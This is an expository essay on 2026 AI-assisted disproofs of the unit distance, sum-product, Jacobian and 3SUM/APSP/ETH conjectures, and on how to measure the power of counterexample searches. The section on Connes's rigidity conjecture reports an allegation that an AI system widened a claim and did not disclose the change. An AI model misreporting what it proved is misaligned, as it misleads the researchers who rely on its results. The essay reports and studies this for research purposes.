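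Jiří Matoušek, and later Noga Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann, had proved that, in a certain sense, most ways of measuring distance do obey the conjecture, and OpenAI lists this work as evidence in its favour. But ordinary distance is not typical, because it has a great deal of algebraic structure, which the counterexample uses. If mathematicians counted the typical cases as support and treated Valtr's exception only as an obstacle to a proof, they were weighing the evidence unevenly. One catalogue entry is weak evidence that they did, though whoever wrote it did not know the conjecture would be refuted.

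### How much did belief matter?

Bloom's conditions suggest a rough calculation, here with invented numbers. Suppose that one in ten of the mathematicians who spent serious time on the problem would really try to disprove it, one in ten of those would persist with number fields, and one in ten of those would know enough class field theory. Then one in a thousand would succeed. If all of them had been willing to try a disproof, one in a hundred would have succeeded. Belief in the conjecture can therefore make a tenfold difference even when a counterexample would be hard to find without it.

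The conditions also affect one another. Someone fairly sure the conjecture was false would have had more reason to continue after the fixed-field calculation led nowhere, and to ask a number theorist for help. So the multiplication may understate the effect of belief.

Gowers asks how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct the proof. The first hint is to look for a counterexample. In principle it carries one bit of information, since the only alternative is to look for a proof, but Gowers counts it as more because it would have surprised people so much. Generalising the grid to other number fields is then a fairly routine step. Sawin suggested a much more specific hint to follow that, which is to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded, and thought that even this would probably leave real work to do. On this account, changing people's minds about the conjecture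 would have given them a valuable start, but they would still have had to find the hardest step.

Lack of specialist knowledge explains less than it first seemed to. After the refutation, someone using Anthropic's Mythos model found a construction that needs only number fields built from many square roots and gives n^(1 + c/log log log n) unit distances. The extra exponent still shrinks to zero, so this doesn't refute the n^(1+o(1)) conjecture, but it does refute Erdős's sharper original guess that his grid was the best possible up to the constant c. Lean Reservoir hosts a proof of this weaker refutation, based on a one-page argument by Levent Alpöge and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Tao can easily imagine a history in which people found the square-root construction first and only later realised that Golod and Shafarevich's towers would improve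 it. In that history, a combinatorialist with a modest knowledge of number fields could have made the first discovery.

I think belief in the conjecture mainly explains why so few people looked for a counterexample, and the misleading calculation explains why looking briefly wasn't enough. The testimony doesn't show how much each mattered. OpenAI solicited the companion paper, and Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem* notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. That doesn't make the remarks insincere, and some of them are quite critical. The larger problem is that several contributors had no memories of working on the conjecture. Wood and Shankar had never come across it, and Litt had seen the statement but knew little of its history, though all three were well placed to check the number theory. The direct testimony about what people tried comes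 mostly from Gowers, who never considered a disproof, and Tsimerman, who attempted one. Bloom's judgement about everyone else is an inference from what Erdős believed. Nobody has counted the attempts, and failed searches for a counterexample would have left little trace.

Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a completed proof obvious in hindsight. Wood's imagined group of experts might well have succeeded, but people who have just read a solution can't easily judge how long they would have needed without it. Wood also points out that one success doesn't account for the times when AI systems claimed a proof and were wrong.

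OpenAI later measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computation. This is useful because the success rate on a known counterexample directly estimates detection power. But the rate will overestimate the models' success on other problems, because OpenAI chose this one after a model had already solved it.

### The sum-product conjecture falls next

Later events are in some ways better evidence than anyone's memories. In the 1970s Erdős had made another conjecture, about how many different sums and products can be formed from two members of a finite set of numbers. The numbers from 1 to 10 give only 19 different sums but 42 different products. The powers of two from 1 to 512 give only 19 products but 55 sums, the most that ten numbers can produce. According to the sum-product conjecture, no large set has both counts well below the maximum. For a set A of size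 |A|, at least one of the two counts should be |A|^(2−o(1)) or more.

On 28 May 2026, eight days after OpenAI's announcement, Schildkraut (2026) presented a disproof of the sum-product conjecture for real numbers in a talk at Stanford. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) give the full argument in *The Sum-Product Conjecture Is False for Real Numbers*. They construct arbitrarily large sets A for which the number of distinct sums and the number of distinct products are both at most |A|^(2−c), with c around 0.00000087.

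They started from an example by Antal Balog and Trevor Wooley, who multiplied every number in a short geometric progression, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, by every number in an interval. The progression limits the number of products, and the interval limits the number of sums. But a geometric progression spreads out so quickly that the reduction is only logarithmic, too small to refute the conjecture.

Number fields of high degree have a much denser supply of multipliers. Each field has its own version of the whole numbers, and a unit is one whose reciprocal is also one of them. For example, 1 + √2 is a unit because its reciprocal is √2 − 1. In the degree-d fields that Bloom and colleagues use, the units form a kind of grid in d − 1 dimensions, so there are exponentially many of moderate size, and multiplying two units always gives another. They replace the progression with these units and the interval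 with a d-dimensional box. The number of products is then smaller than |A|² by a factor of at least 2^d. Since |A| grows only exponentially with d, the number of products is at most |A|^(2−c) for some fixed c > 0, while the number of sums stays small.

People did nearly all of this work. Bloom and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on, and it suggested a short proof of one lemma. They found it curious that they needed far less number theory than the unit distance counterexample required. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarks that the ideas already existed, but the right combination was hard to find and algebraic number theory is not a standard tool in the area.

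A conjecture that had stood for about fifty years was disproved within eight days of people learning that a similar one was false. Bloom and colleagues write that OpenAI's unit distance result inspired them to "revisit" the possibility of a disproof with fields of large degree, so they had apparently considered it before. The result gave them a good reason to pursue it, which fits Wood's view that mathematicians could have found such counterexamples once they had cause to look. But it also gave them a technique, and we can't tell whether they had been missing the reason or the technique. A cleaner test would be to tell some experts only that a conjecture is false and see how far they get.

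The disproof leaves the conjecture open for ordinary whole numbers, because the degree of the fields has to grow with the size of the set. Whole numbers were Erdős's main interest from the start, so restricting the conjecture to them is not the kind of rescue Lakatos disliked. The disproof does change how people should look for a proof, because most of the partial results so far use no number theory and apply equally to real numbers, where the conjecture is now known to fail. Their methods therefore can't prove it for whole numbers without a new ingredient.

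## The Jacobian conjecture and searches through lists of problems

Two months after the unit distance refutation, a mathematician using a publicly available model disproved the Jacobian conjecture with a formula short enough for a social media post. Many experts already suspected that the conjecture was false, so belief in it doesn't explain why people had missed the formula. One success doesn't show how often such searches work, but in 2026 a few groups began to measure this by running models through long lists of open problems.

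### Undoing a polynomial map

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One example sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), so (1, 2) becomes (5, 2). You can undo it by subtracting the square of the second number from the first, and this inverse is also a polynomial map.

The Jacobian determinant measures whether a map merges points that are close together. For a map with two outputs f and g, it is

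(∂f/∂x)(∂g/∂y) − (∂f/∂y)(∂g/∂x),

where ∂f/∂x is the rate at which f changes as x changes. For the example above this is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0, which equals 1 at every point. For the map that sends (x, y) to (x², y) it is 2x, which is zero when x is zero. That map sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0), so nothing can undo it.

The Jacobian conjecture is that if a polynomial map in any number of complex variables has the same nonzero Jacobian determinant everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes it. In other words, if a polynomial map never sends two nearby points to the same point, it never sends two distant points to the same point either.

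Mathematicians long credited the conjecture to Ott-Heinrich Keller, who posed it in 1939. But *On the origin of the Jacobian conjecture* (Rodríguez Díaz, 2025) traced it to an 1884 paper by Ludwig Kraus, who presented it as a theorem with a proof that fails at the final step. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* adds that two eminent twentieth-century mathematicians, Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, also offered proofs with subtle errors.

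*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) also describes valid partial results. Stuart Wang proved the conjecture for maps of degree at most 2 in any number of variables, and Tzuong-Tsieng Moh verified it for two variables up to degree 100. Gao also mentions, as an early warning, Sergey Pinchuk's polynomial map of the real plane, which sends different points to the same point although its Jacobian determinant is never zero. The map doesn't refute the conjecture, which requires a constant determinant, but it showed that a similar claim was false.

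Experts distinguished the two-variable case from cases with more variables. A 2015 book quoted on Harvard University's *Keller Jacobian Conjecture* page says that people widely believed the conjecture in two dimensions but suspected it was false in higher ones. Edward Formanek wrote in 2011 that there was strong evidence only for the two-variable case. So the conjecture did not seem settled in three dimensions, but nobody had managed to refute it.

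### A counterexample that fits in a post

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the conjecture was false. As Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts, Alpöge thanked Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago for asking about the problem and Claude Fable 5 for working on it during the World Cup final. The counterexample turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

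- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone can check that the map sends different points to the same three outputs. At (0, 0, −1/4), the outputs are −1/4, 0 and 0. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so the first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also gives these outputs, so the map has no inverse.

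The other half of the check is showing that the determinant is constant. This requires computing nine derivatives and expanding the determinant, where everything cancels except −2. The calculation is tedious by hand, but computer algebra software does it almost instantly. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verified the map in the proof checker Isabelle by 20 July, and other people posted Lean checks the same day.

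The map also refutes the conjecture in every higher dimension, because you can add variables and leave them unchanged, as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) explains. It doesn't settle the two-variable case, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes as the one experts mostly care about. People had singled out that case long before July, so the restriction to two variables wasn't invented to escape the counterexample.

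### Why nobody had found it

Trying coefficients at random would have been hopeless. According to *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), the Jacobian determinant of a degree-seven map can have about 1,300 nonconstant terms, all of which have to cancel. Three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients in total to adjust.

Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how someone could have found the map without AI. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) starts from the fact that if a polynomial map can be undone, none of its outputs factorises, but the third output of Alpöge's map factorises as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). To find a counterexample, it is therefore enough to choose an output that factorises and find two others that make the determinant constant.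 Van den Essen chose x + x²y + x³z, made the simplest available choice at each later step, and reached essentially Alpöge's map after a few pages of elementary algebra.

So a person could have found the counterexample, at least if they knew where to look. Van den Essen did know, because a former student, Stefan Maubach, had pointed out the peculiar third output of Alpöge's map. The starting point was a simpler polynomial, x + x²y, which a theorem from 1955 rules out in two variables. The finished calculation shows that extending it to three variables works, but van den Essen first thought this would be "too much to hope for". People can doubt a conjecture and still abandon the right approach because it looks unpromising, as with the number fields in the unit distance problem. Others may have been closer to the counterexample. Alpöge later said that Alexander Borisov, Ofer Gabber and Adrian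 Vasiu should get credit for earlier work to the extent that it had come near the result.

### What a bare counterexample teaches

Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia, says in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing" except that there are a lot of polynomials, which machines can check more easily than people. Smithsonian Magazine quotes Blumberg's analogy of Moses coming down the mountain with a tablet that reads "Cancer can be cured". You would want to learn something from the answer as well as have it. Mathew made a similar complaint in Roytburg's (2026) Fortune article, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, wishing "to be able to tell a story" about why the map works.

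Within two days, Terence Tao's What's new post explained the map in terms of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Pairs that are far apart can give the same cubic. For example, (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) comes from three different pairs, because any of its three factors can be the linear one. Nearby pairs give different cubics, provided the linear factor's root isn't also a root of the quadratic, because changing a pair slightly moves the roots only slightly, and you can still tell which root came from the linear factor. A counterexample also requires a three-dimensional slice of these pairs that a polynomial change of variables turns into ordinary space. One slice works, though Tao had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for that part.

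Gao soon constructed further counterexamples, and *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) derived properties that every counterexample must have. MathWorld describes a related claim, the Hessian conjecture, which is now open only in dimension four. If it holds there, the Jacobian conjecture holds in two variables.

Blumberg is right that the formula contained none of this and that people had to work it out afterwards, but they had a reason to do so only once the formula existed. The objection also matters less outside pure mathematics. If a safety argument depends on a false claim, the people relying on it need to know that the claim is false, even if nobody can yet explain why.

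### Counting the failures

Alpöge's post didn't mention how many other conjectures the model had tried without success. OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, and Willison (2026) noticed that the company hadn't disclosed how many others it had spent money on without solving. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator".

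Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes two searches by Google DeepMind for which the number of problems tried is known. In January 2026 a team reported running Gemini on 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's website listed as open. Gemini solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include both proofs and literature finds, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. The model also produced many wrong answers, and *LeanMarathon* (2026) notes that only 6.5 per cent of the 200 candidate solutions the team graded were "meaningfully correct".

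In May a separate DeepMind team ran an agent called AlphaProof Nexus on 353 statements written in Lean. It resolved nine, or 2.5 per cent, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements belong to seven problems, and that the agent unambiguously resolved four of those problems. It settled only a variant of a fifth and only two of the three parts of a sixth.

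At least two of the DeepMind results were disproofs. In problem 26, the agent disproved a weaker version of the claim, which is a stronger result than disproving the original. In problem 741, it disproved the claim under one possible meaning of "density" and proved it under another. According to *Eureka* (2026), a basic loop could match all nine successes, though it cost more on the hardest problems. In that loop, a model writes a proof, Lean checks it and the model tries again.

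Adamczewski and Bloom set a harder test, with 68 problems that Bloom had picked in advance for their interest and difficulty. Models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with no human help and at most $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and four other models resolved none. Astra's run cost at most $20,400, or about $10,000 per solution.

OpenAI's October 2026 release was far larger. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, counts 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major problems, and adds that the AI solved under 10 per cent of the problems it was given. The list must therefore have contained more than 3,700 problems. Fortnow doesn't separate proofs from disproofs. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) surveys AI-assisted results and marks the disproofs, including a disproof of a 1979 graph theory conjecture, but it treats its table as a sample of what people announce rather than a definitive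 count.

These rates depend as much on the list as on the model. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Quanta Magazine adds that most are in areas of mathematics where language models do unusually well.

The rates also don't measure detection power, because they count proofs and disproofs together, while detection power concerns only false claims. Assume the two disproofs above were the only ones among DeepMind's 353 statements. If a tenth of the statements were false, the agent disproved two of about 35 false statements, a detection power of roughly 0.06. If only one in a hundred was false, it disproved more than half of them. Nobody knows how many were false, so the search could have been very weak or fairly strong.

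### Sra's collection and its rules

Suvrit Sra, a mathematician and computer scientist at the Technical University of Munich, has collected only refutations. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (Sra, 2026) presents more than 15 counterexamples found with GPT Pro over 12 months, with code for checking them. Most concern claims that only specialists would know. For example, a 2009 problem list asked whether one coefficient in a certain expansion of a polynomial is always at most five times another. GPT-5 Pro found a product of five simple factors for which the coefficients are 7,125 and 1,281. Five times 1,281 is 6,405, so the answer is no.

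At least three of the claims come from Sra's own earlier work. One was that a machine learning algorithm's updates never make a model fit its data worse, which a two-by-two matrix refutes. A claim by another author had appeared as a theorem in a 2026 paper. Testing your own old claims seems a good use of these systems, since you know what you meant and are less likely to have to argue about it afterwards.

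Sra admits a counterexample to the collection only if it satisfies three criteria:

1. The claim appeared in public before anyone looked for the counterexample.
2. The counterexample respects all the original conditions and quantifiers (words such as "every" and "some").
3. Others can verify it independently, for example by exact arithmetic or with a proof assistant.

Requiring prior publication stops people from inventing weak claims to refute. This would be especially useful in alignment, where a critic can easily attack a version of an argument that nobody held. Under the requirement to keep the original conditions, Sra excludes refutations of a modified claim, even a more natural one, unless somebody had already published that claim. The criteria don't cover failed searches, so the collection shows what kinds of claims these systems can refute, but not how often they succeed.

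### A disproof of the wrong claim

A dispute that Sra mentions in a footnote shows why the original conditions matter. Alain Connes's rigidity conjecture is about groups, which are collections of operations that you can combine and undo, such as rotations. It says that, for certain infinite groups, an algebra built from the group contains enough information to recover the group. The conjecture covers only groups in which the identity, the operation that changes nothing, is the only element that commutes with every other element. In August 2026 Sra reported an allegation that an AI system's claimed disproof was invalid because the system had used a group with infinitely many elements that commute with every other element, and had not disclosed this.

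If the allegation is right, the disproof would not refute the conjecture even if every calculation in it were correct. Lakatos's characters protected Euler's formula by narrowing the claim after they saw the hollow cube. The system would have done the reverse, widening the claim until a counterexample existed. An automated search is prone to this mistake because a conclusion is usually easier to violate after one of the conditions is dropped, and a search through thousands of cases has many chances to drop one.

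Formal checking can catch the mistake if someone has written the conditions down correctly. Adamczewski and Bloom use a program called Comparator, which accepts a proof only if its statement, including every definition it relies on, is identical to a trusted copy. Where AI had translated a problem into Lean, Bloom read the translation to check that it matched the original. For a claim in alignment, someone would often have to write the trusted copy from scratch, because the conditions exist only in people's heads.

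### What a failed search is worth

Most searches will find nothing. Suppose a field relies on 100 claims and is rightly 90 per cent confident in each, so about ten are false. Searching all 100 with a detection power of 0.3 would refute about three of those ten. That leaves about seven false claims among the remaining 97, so each still has a 7.2 per cent chance of being false.

| Detection power | False claims refuted | False claims left | Chance that a survivor is false |
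|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.3 | 9.7 of 99.7 | 9.7% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 of 97 | 7.2% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 of 91 | 1.1% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.1 of 90.1 | 0.1% |

Repeating a weak search helps if the attempts fail for unrelated reasons. Three unsuccessful independent searches, each with a power of 0.3, would reduce the chance from 10 per cent to 3.7 per cent. But if one model makes all three attempts and overlooks the same idea each time, the second and third add almost nothing.

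Detection power is hard to estimate because it varies so much between claims, and because a search can fail for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. *h1* (2026) reports repeated attempts on Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had already resolved. All 16 runs on problem 125 ended in timeout errors from the Lean software. If the problem had still been open, someone who knew only that 16 attempts had failed might have concluded that it was very hard. Prompt wording also matters, since some users get further when their prompts hide that a problem is open.

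One could measure how often a system rediscovers known results. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) includes a benchmark for this, made up of problems that people or AI systems have already resolved. But a model may have read the solutions during training. And as with OpenAI's repeated runs on the unit distance problem, a system's success on claims that somebody has already refuted will tend to overestimate its power to detect false claims among those that have survived.

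### Planting false claims

A more controlled method is to plant claims that are known to be false. Researchers would take true theorems, alter some by removing a condition or strengthening a conclusion, and confirm that each altered version has a counterexample. They would then mix these with similar-looking true claims and give the system the whole list, with the same instructions and budget as in the real search. The share of planted claims it refutes estimates its detection power. Its answers on the true claims show how often it announces a false refutation.

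The Jacobian conjecture is a good example. Van den Essen cites a theorem by Arne Magnus that a map of two variables with a constant nonzero determinant can be undone if either output has a prime number as its degree. Someone could plant the same claim for three variables. Alpöge's map refutes this plausible claim because its outputs have degrees 7, 6 and 5, and both 7 and 5 are prime. The test would be fair only for a model whose training ended before July 2026.

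The estimate doesn't need to be very precise. If a system refutes 12 of 40 planted claims, its detection power on claims like these is probably between about 0.18 and 0.45. A failed search would then reduce a 10 per cent chance of falsehood to between about 5.8 and 8.4 per cent. Even the lower figure is too high to treat the claim as settled.

The main weakness is that planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Removing a condition from a theorem often creates a trivial counterexample, such as zero or an empty set, which experts would have noticed long ago in a real conjecture. The planted list should therefore include claims that experts believed for years before they were refuted, and the models tested on them should have been trained before the refutation. The unit distance and sum-product conjectures qualify, but only a few such claims are available, and each stops being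 useful for testing newer models whose training data includes the refutation.

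## The hardness hypotheses of computer science

Relatively little research depended on the unit distance or Jacobian conjectures. Theoretical computer science is a closer parallel to alignment, because researchers there had spent decades building on assumptions that nobody could prove. Each assumption is that no algorithm for a particular problem is substantially faster than the known ones, so a single faster algorithm refutes it. In October 2026, AI systems found algorithms that refute four of these assumptions.

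### Three problems and four hypotheses

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of numbers contains three that add up to zero. The list −7, −3, 1, 2, 5, 9 does, because −7 + 2 + 5 = 0. With n numbers, trying every triple takes about n³ steps. Ryan Williams explained a faster method to Peterman in *MIT Complexity Theorist*. You sort the list and fix one number, say −7, then look for two others that add up to 7. You put your left finger on the smallest remaining number and your right finger on the largest. The sum −3 + 9 is too small, so you move the left finger up to 1. Now 1 + 9 is too big, so you move the right finger down to 5. Then 1 + 5 is too small, so you move the left finger up to 2 and find 2 + 5 = 7. Each fixed number takes at most about n moves, so trying all n of them takes about n² steps.

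The 3SUM hypothesis is that no algorithm solves 3SUM in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε > 0. People had found algorithms faster than n², but only by logarithmic factors, which the hypothesis allows.

All-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network. If the road from A to B is 3 km, the road from B to C is 4 km and the direct road from A to C is 10 km, the shortest distance from A to C is 7 km. The textbook algorithm tries every point as a stopover between every pair, which takes about n³ steps for n points. The APSP hypothesis is that no algorithm for this problem has an exponent below 3.

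The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true. The formula is a list of clauses with three alternatives each, such as (x or y or z) and (not x or y or not z) and (x or not y or z). Making x and y both true satisfies all three. With n variables there are 2^n assignments, but you don't have to try them all. One of the eight combinations of values for a clause's three variables makes the clause false, so you only need to explore the other seven. This takes about 1.91^n steps, and better methods reduce the base further.

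The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that such reductions have a limit. Lance Fortnow defines it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as the claim that, for some c > 0, every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Under the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), the best possible base approaches 2 as clauses get longer, so trying every assignment is close to optimal for formulas with long clauses. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH would also refute SETH.

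### Results that depend on an "if"

Computer scientists can rarely prove that a problem has no fast algorithm, so they usually settle for a conditional result, a proof that no fast algorithm exists if some unproved hypothesis is true.

One example is the problem of finding three points that lie on a straight line among n points in the plane. Anka Gajentaan and Mark Overmars connected this problem to 3SUM in 1995. If each number x is turned into the point (x, x³), three such points lie on a line exactly when their numbers add up to zero. For example, 1, 2 and −3 become (1, 1), (2, 8) and (−3, −27), which all lie on a line of slope 7. An algorithm that found such lines in n^1.9 steps would therefore solve 3SUM in about as many steps. If the 3SUM hypothesis was true, no such algorithm existed, and geometers had a good reason not to look for one.

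That reason has now gone, although the translation from numbers to points is still correct. The translation only turns 3SUM problems into geometry problems, not the reverse, so it doesn't provide a faster way to find lines. Whether a faster way exists is open again, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) note in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*.

A more famous conditional result concerns edit distance, the fewest single-letter changes that turn one string into another. The edit distance between "kitten" and "sitting" is three. The standard algorithm takes about n² steps for strings of length n, and in 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that no algorithm has a smaller exponent unless SETH is false.

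Their argument starts by splitting a formula's n variables into two halves and listing all N = 2^(n/2) assignments of each half, along with the clauses each assignment leaves unsatisfied. The formula has a solution if some pair of assignments, one from each list, has no unsatisfied clause in common. If you could search all N × N pairs in N^1.9 steps, you could solve the formula in 2^(0.95n) steps, which SETH rules out for long enough clauses. Backurs and Indyk then encoded the two lists as strings whose edit distance shows whether such a pair exists.

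SETH is false, so their theorem is no longer a reason to think that n² is optimal. However, the translation doesn't depend on the length of the clauses. It works equally well from a weaker hypothesis, which allows clauses of unlimited length and is still open according to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026). The claim that n² is optimal for edit distance has therefore lost its best-known support but not all of it, and you have to read the proof to find this out.

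### How the new algorithms work

An internal Anthropic model found the algorithm that refutes the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. It solves 3SUM in n^1.9992 steps and APSP in n^2.9995. Both results come from a faster method for a third problem, to which researchers had already reduced the other two. The task in that problem is to find which pairs overlap, given two large families of sets and a list of pairs.

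You can write each set as a row of 0s and 1s, with a column for each possible member. Multiplying two rows column by column and adding up the results gives the number of members they share. For example, (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1) share two. The table of all overlaps is therefore a matrix product, and fast methods exist for computing matrix products.

Researchers could either compute each requested overlap separately or compute the whole table and look up the ones they wanted. With N sets in each family, D possible members and N²/√D requests, the first option takes about N²√D steps and the second about N². Many experts considered this overlap problem one of the most reliably hard in the field.

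The new algorithm does only part of the work of computing the table. Fast matrix multiplication saves time by computing intermediate products that many entries share. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) uses a version in which each entry is the sum of six shared products, minus one product that only that entry uses. The algorithm applies this rule to smaller and smaller blocks and skips every branch that leads to no requested entry.

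With most methods of matrix multiplication this wouldn't save much, because nearly every branch would be needed for some requested entry. It does work with an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981 and Don Coppersmith used a year later. If D is small enough compared with N, the total falls to about N²/D^0.063 steps, which is fewer than it takes to write down the table.

None of this helps in practice. Going from n² to n^1.9992 saves about 1 per cent of the steps for a list of a million numbers. To halve the number of steps, you would need a list of 2^1250 numbers, or more than 10^376. These figures also ignore the algorithm's constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous".

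Two companies independently refuted ETH later in October. OpenAI announced its proof on 26 October. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal model had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. Both algorithms count a formula's solutions instead of just looking for one. The count is a sum of 2^n terms, one per assignment, each 1 if the assignment satisfies every clause and 0 otherwise. For large enough n, the algorithms compute the exact total in far fewer than 2^n steps.

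OpenAI's algorithm takes 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps and works for clauses of any fixed length. Under ETH, the exponent would have to stay above cn for some fixed c > 0, but here the exponent divided by n shrinks very slowly to zero. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent would still be about 0.66n for a formula with 2^100 variables and 0.13n for one with 2^10,000.

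In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the paper's own settings to calculate when the algorithm starts to differ from trying every assignment. This happens only when the number of variables and clauses reaches 2^131071, which has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store such a formula. Fortnow adds that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

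Brunner and colleagues show that many results based on ETH still hold, almost unchanged, under an older assumption. This assumption, proposed by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt in 1990, is that no algorithm solves these formulas in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0, where L is the formula's length. The new algorithms don't come close to violating it. For example, ETH implied that deciding whether three colours suffice for a network of n points takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0. The older assumption still rules out solving this problem in 2^(n^0.99) steps.

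Retreating to a weaker claim after a counterexample can look like the rescues Lakatos's characters attempted for Euler's formula. But Stearns and Hunt published their weaker claim nine years before ETH, so nobody invented it to escape the refutation.

### Why people believed the hypotheses

About two years before the refutations, Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, wrote down his reasons for believing these hypotheses but didn't publish them. In November 2026 he posted the old text in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). It also covers P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

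Gasarch's first reason in each case was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed, and his last reason was "just my opinion". For P ≠ NP, he was more convinced by the Cook–Levin theorem, which shows that a fast algorithm for satisfying formulas would give a fast algorithm for every problem with easily checked solutions. He regretted that there was no such theorem for 3SUM, APSP or ETH. By his count, only about 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to 3SUM, and a similar number to APSP.

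So the main evidence was a long series of failed searches, whose value depends on how likely they were to find a faster algorithm if one existed. For 3SUM, they were probably unlikely to find the kind that turned out to exist. Williams told Peterman that, as far as he knew, all the known algorithms that beat n² were ways of speeding up the finger search, whereas the new one uses matrix multiplication. The equivalent problems did increase the number of people searching, since a faster algorithm for any of them would also have refuted the hypothesis.

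Daniel Kane, Shachar Lovett and Shay Moran had also shown that you can solve 3SUM with only about n log² n simple comparisons, if you don't count the work of deciding which comparisons to make. This didn't refute the 3SUM hypothesis, but it was a reason to wonder whether n² steps were necessary. Nobody had a similar result for satisfying formulas.

SETH was attractive partly because it would mean that many textbook algorithms are already optimal. Williams said that believing it "makes a convenient worldview". Igor Pak had complained about similar reasoning in mathematics.

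People also tend to suspect that a bound is optimal when it is a "pretty number", Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026). An algorithm from 1976 for a common version of the travelling salesman problem finds a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, and some people tried to prove that 1.5 was the limit. In 2020 Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered this factor by about 10⁻³⁶.

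The 3SUM and APSP hypotheses were fragile in the same way. Both specified an exact exponent, which for 3SUM was 2, so an improvement in the fourth decimal place was enough to refute them. For any list you could store, roughly n² steps is still the best anyone can do on 3SUM.

### Open labels and strong beliefs

Very few experts have published probabilities for these hypotheses. Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* reproduces a table of estimates by Ryan Williams, who gave P ≠ NP 80 per cent, ETH 70 per cent and SETH only 25 per cent. Comparable estimates for 3SUM and APSP don't seem to exist.

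In *NP is Hard* (Computational Complexity, 2018), Fortnow objected that a 20 per cent chance of P = NP was "nearly 20% too high". He argued that people who expect surprises pick out a few surprising results and ignore the many theorems that went as expected, and that complexity theory had seen no major surprises since the early 1990s. Williams in effect replies that new algorithms surprise him all the time, while proofs that a problem is hard rarely do. October's results fit that pattern, but he was still wrong to favour ETH, which he had given a 70 per cent chance of being true.

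Researchers in the field were unusually open about their assumptions. Williams recalls Impagliazzo emphasising that he and his colleagues deliberately called ETH and SETH hypotheses, not conjectures, because they wanted to propose something controversial enough to make people think. Backurs and Indyk put the assumption behind their result in their paper's title. Even so, Gasarch's old text calls the 3SUM, APSP and ETH assumptions "widely believed".

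In the Computational Complexity post *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that computer scientists couldn't be completely confident in the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) but were unlikely to disprove it soon, and that it therefore pointed to the extreme hardness of problems such as edit distance. He was responding to Moshe Vardi, who had complained that press reports called a faster algorithm for edit distance impossible without mentioning that this depends on SETH.

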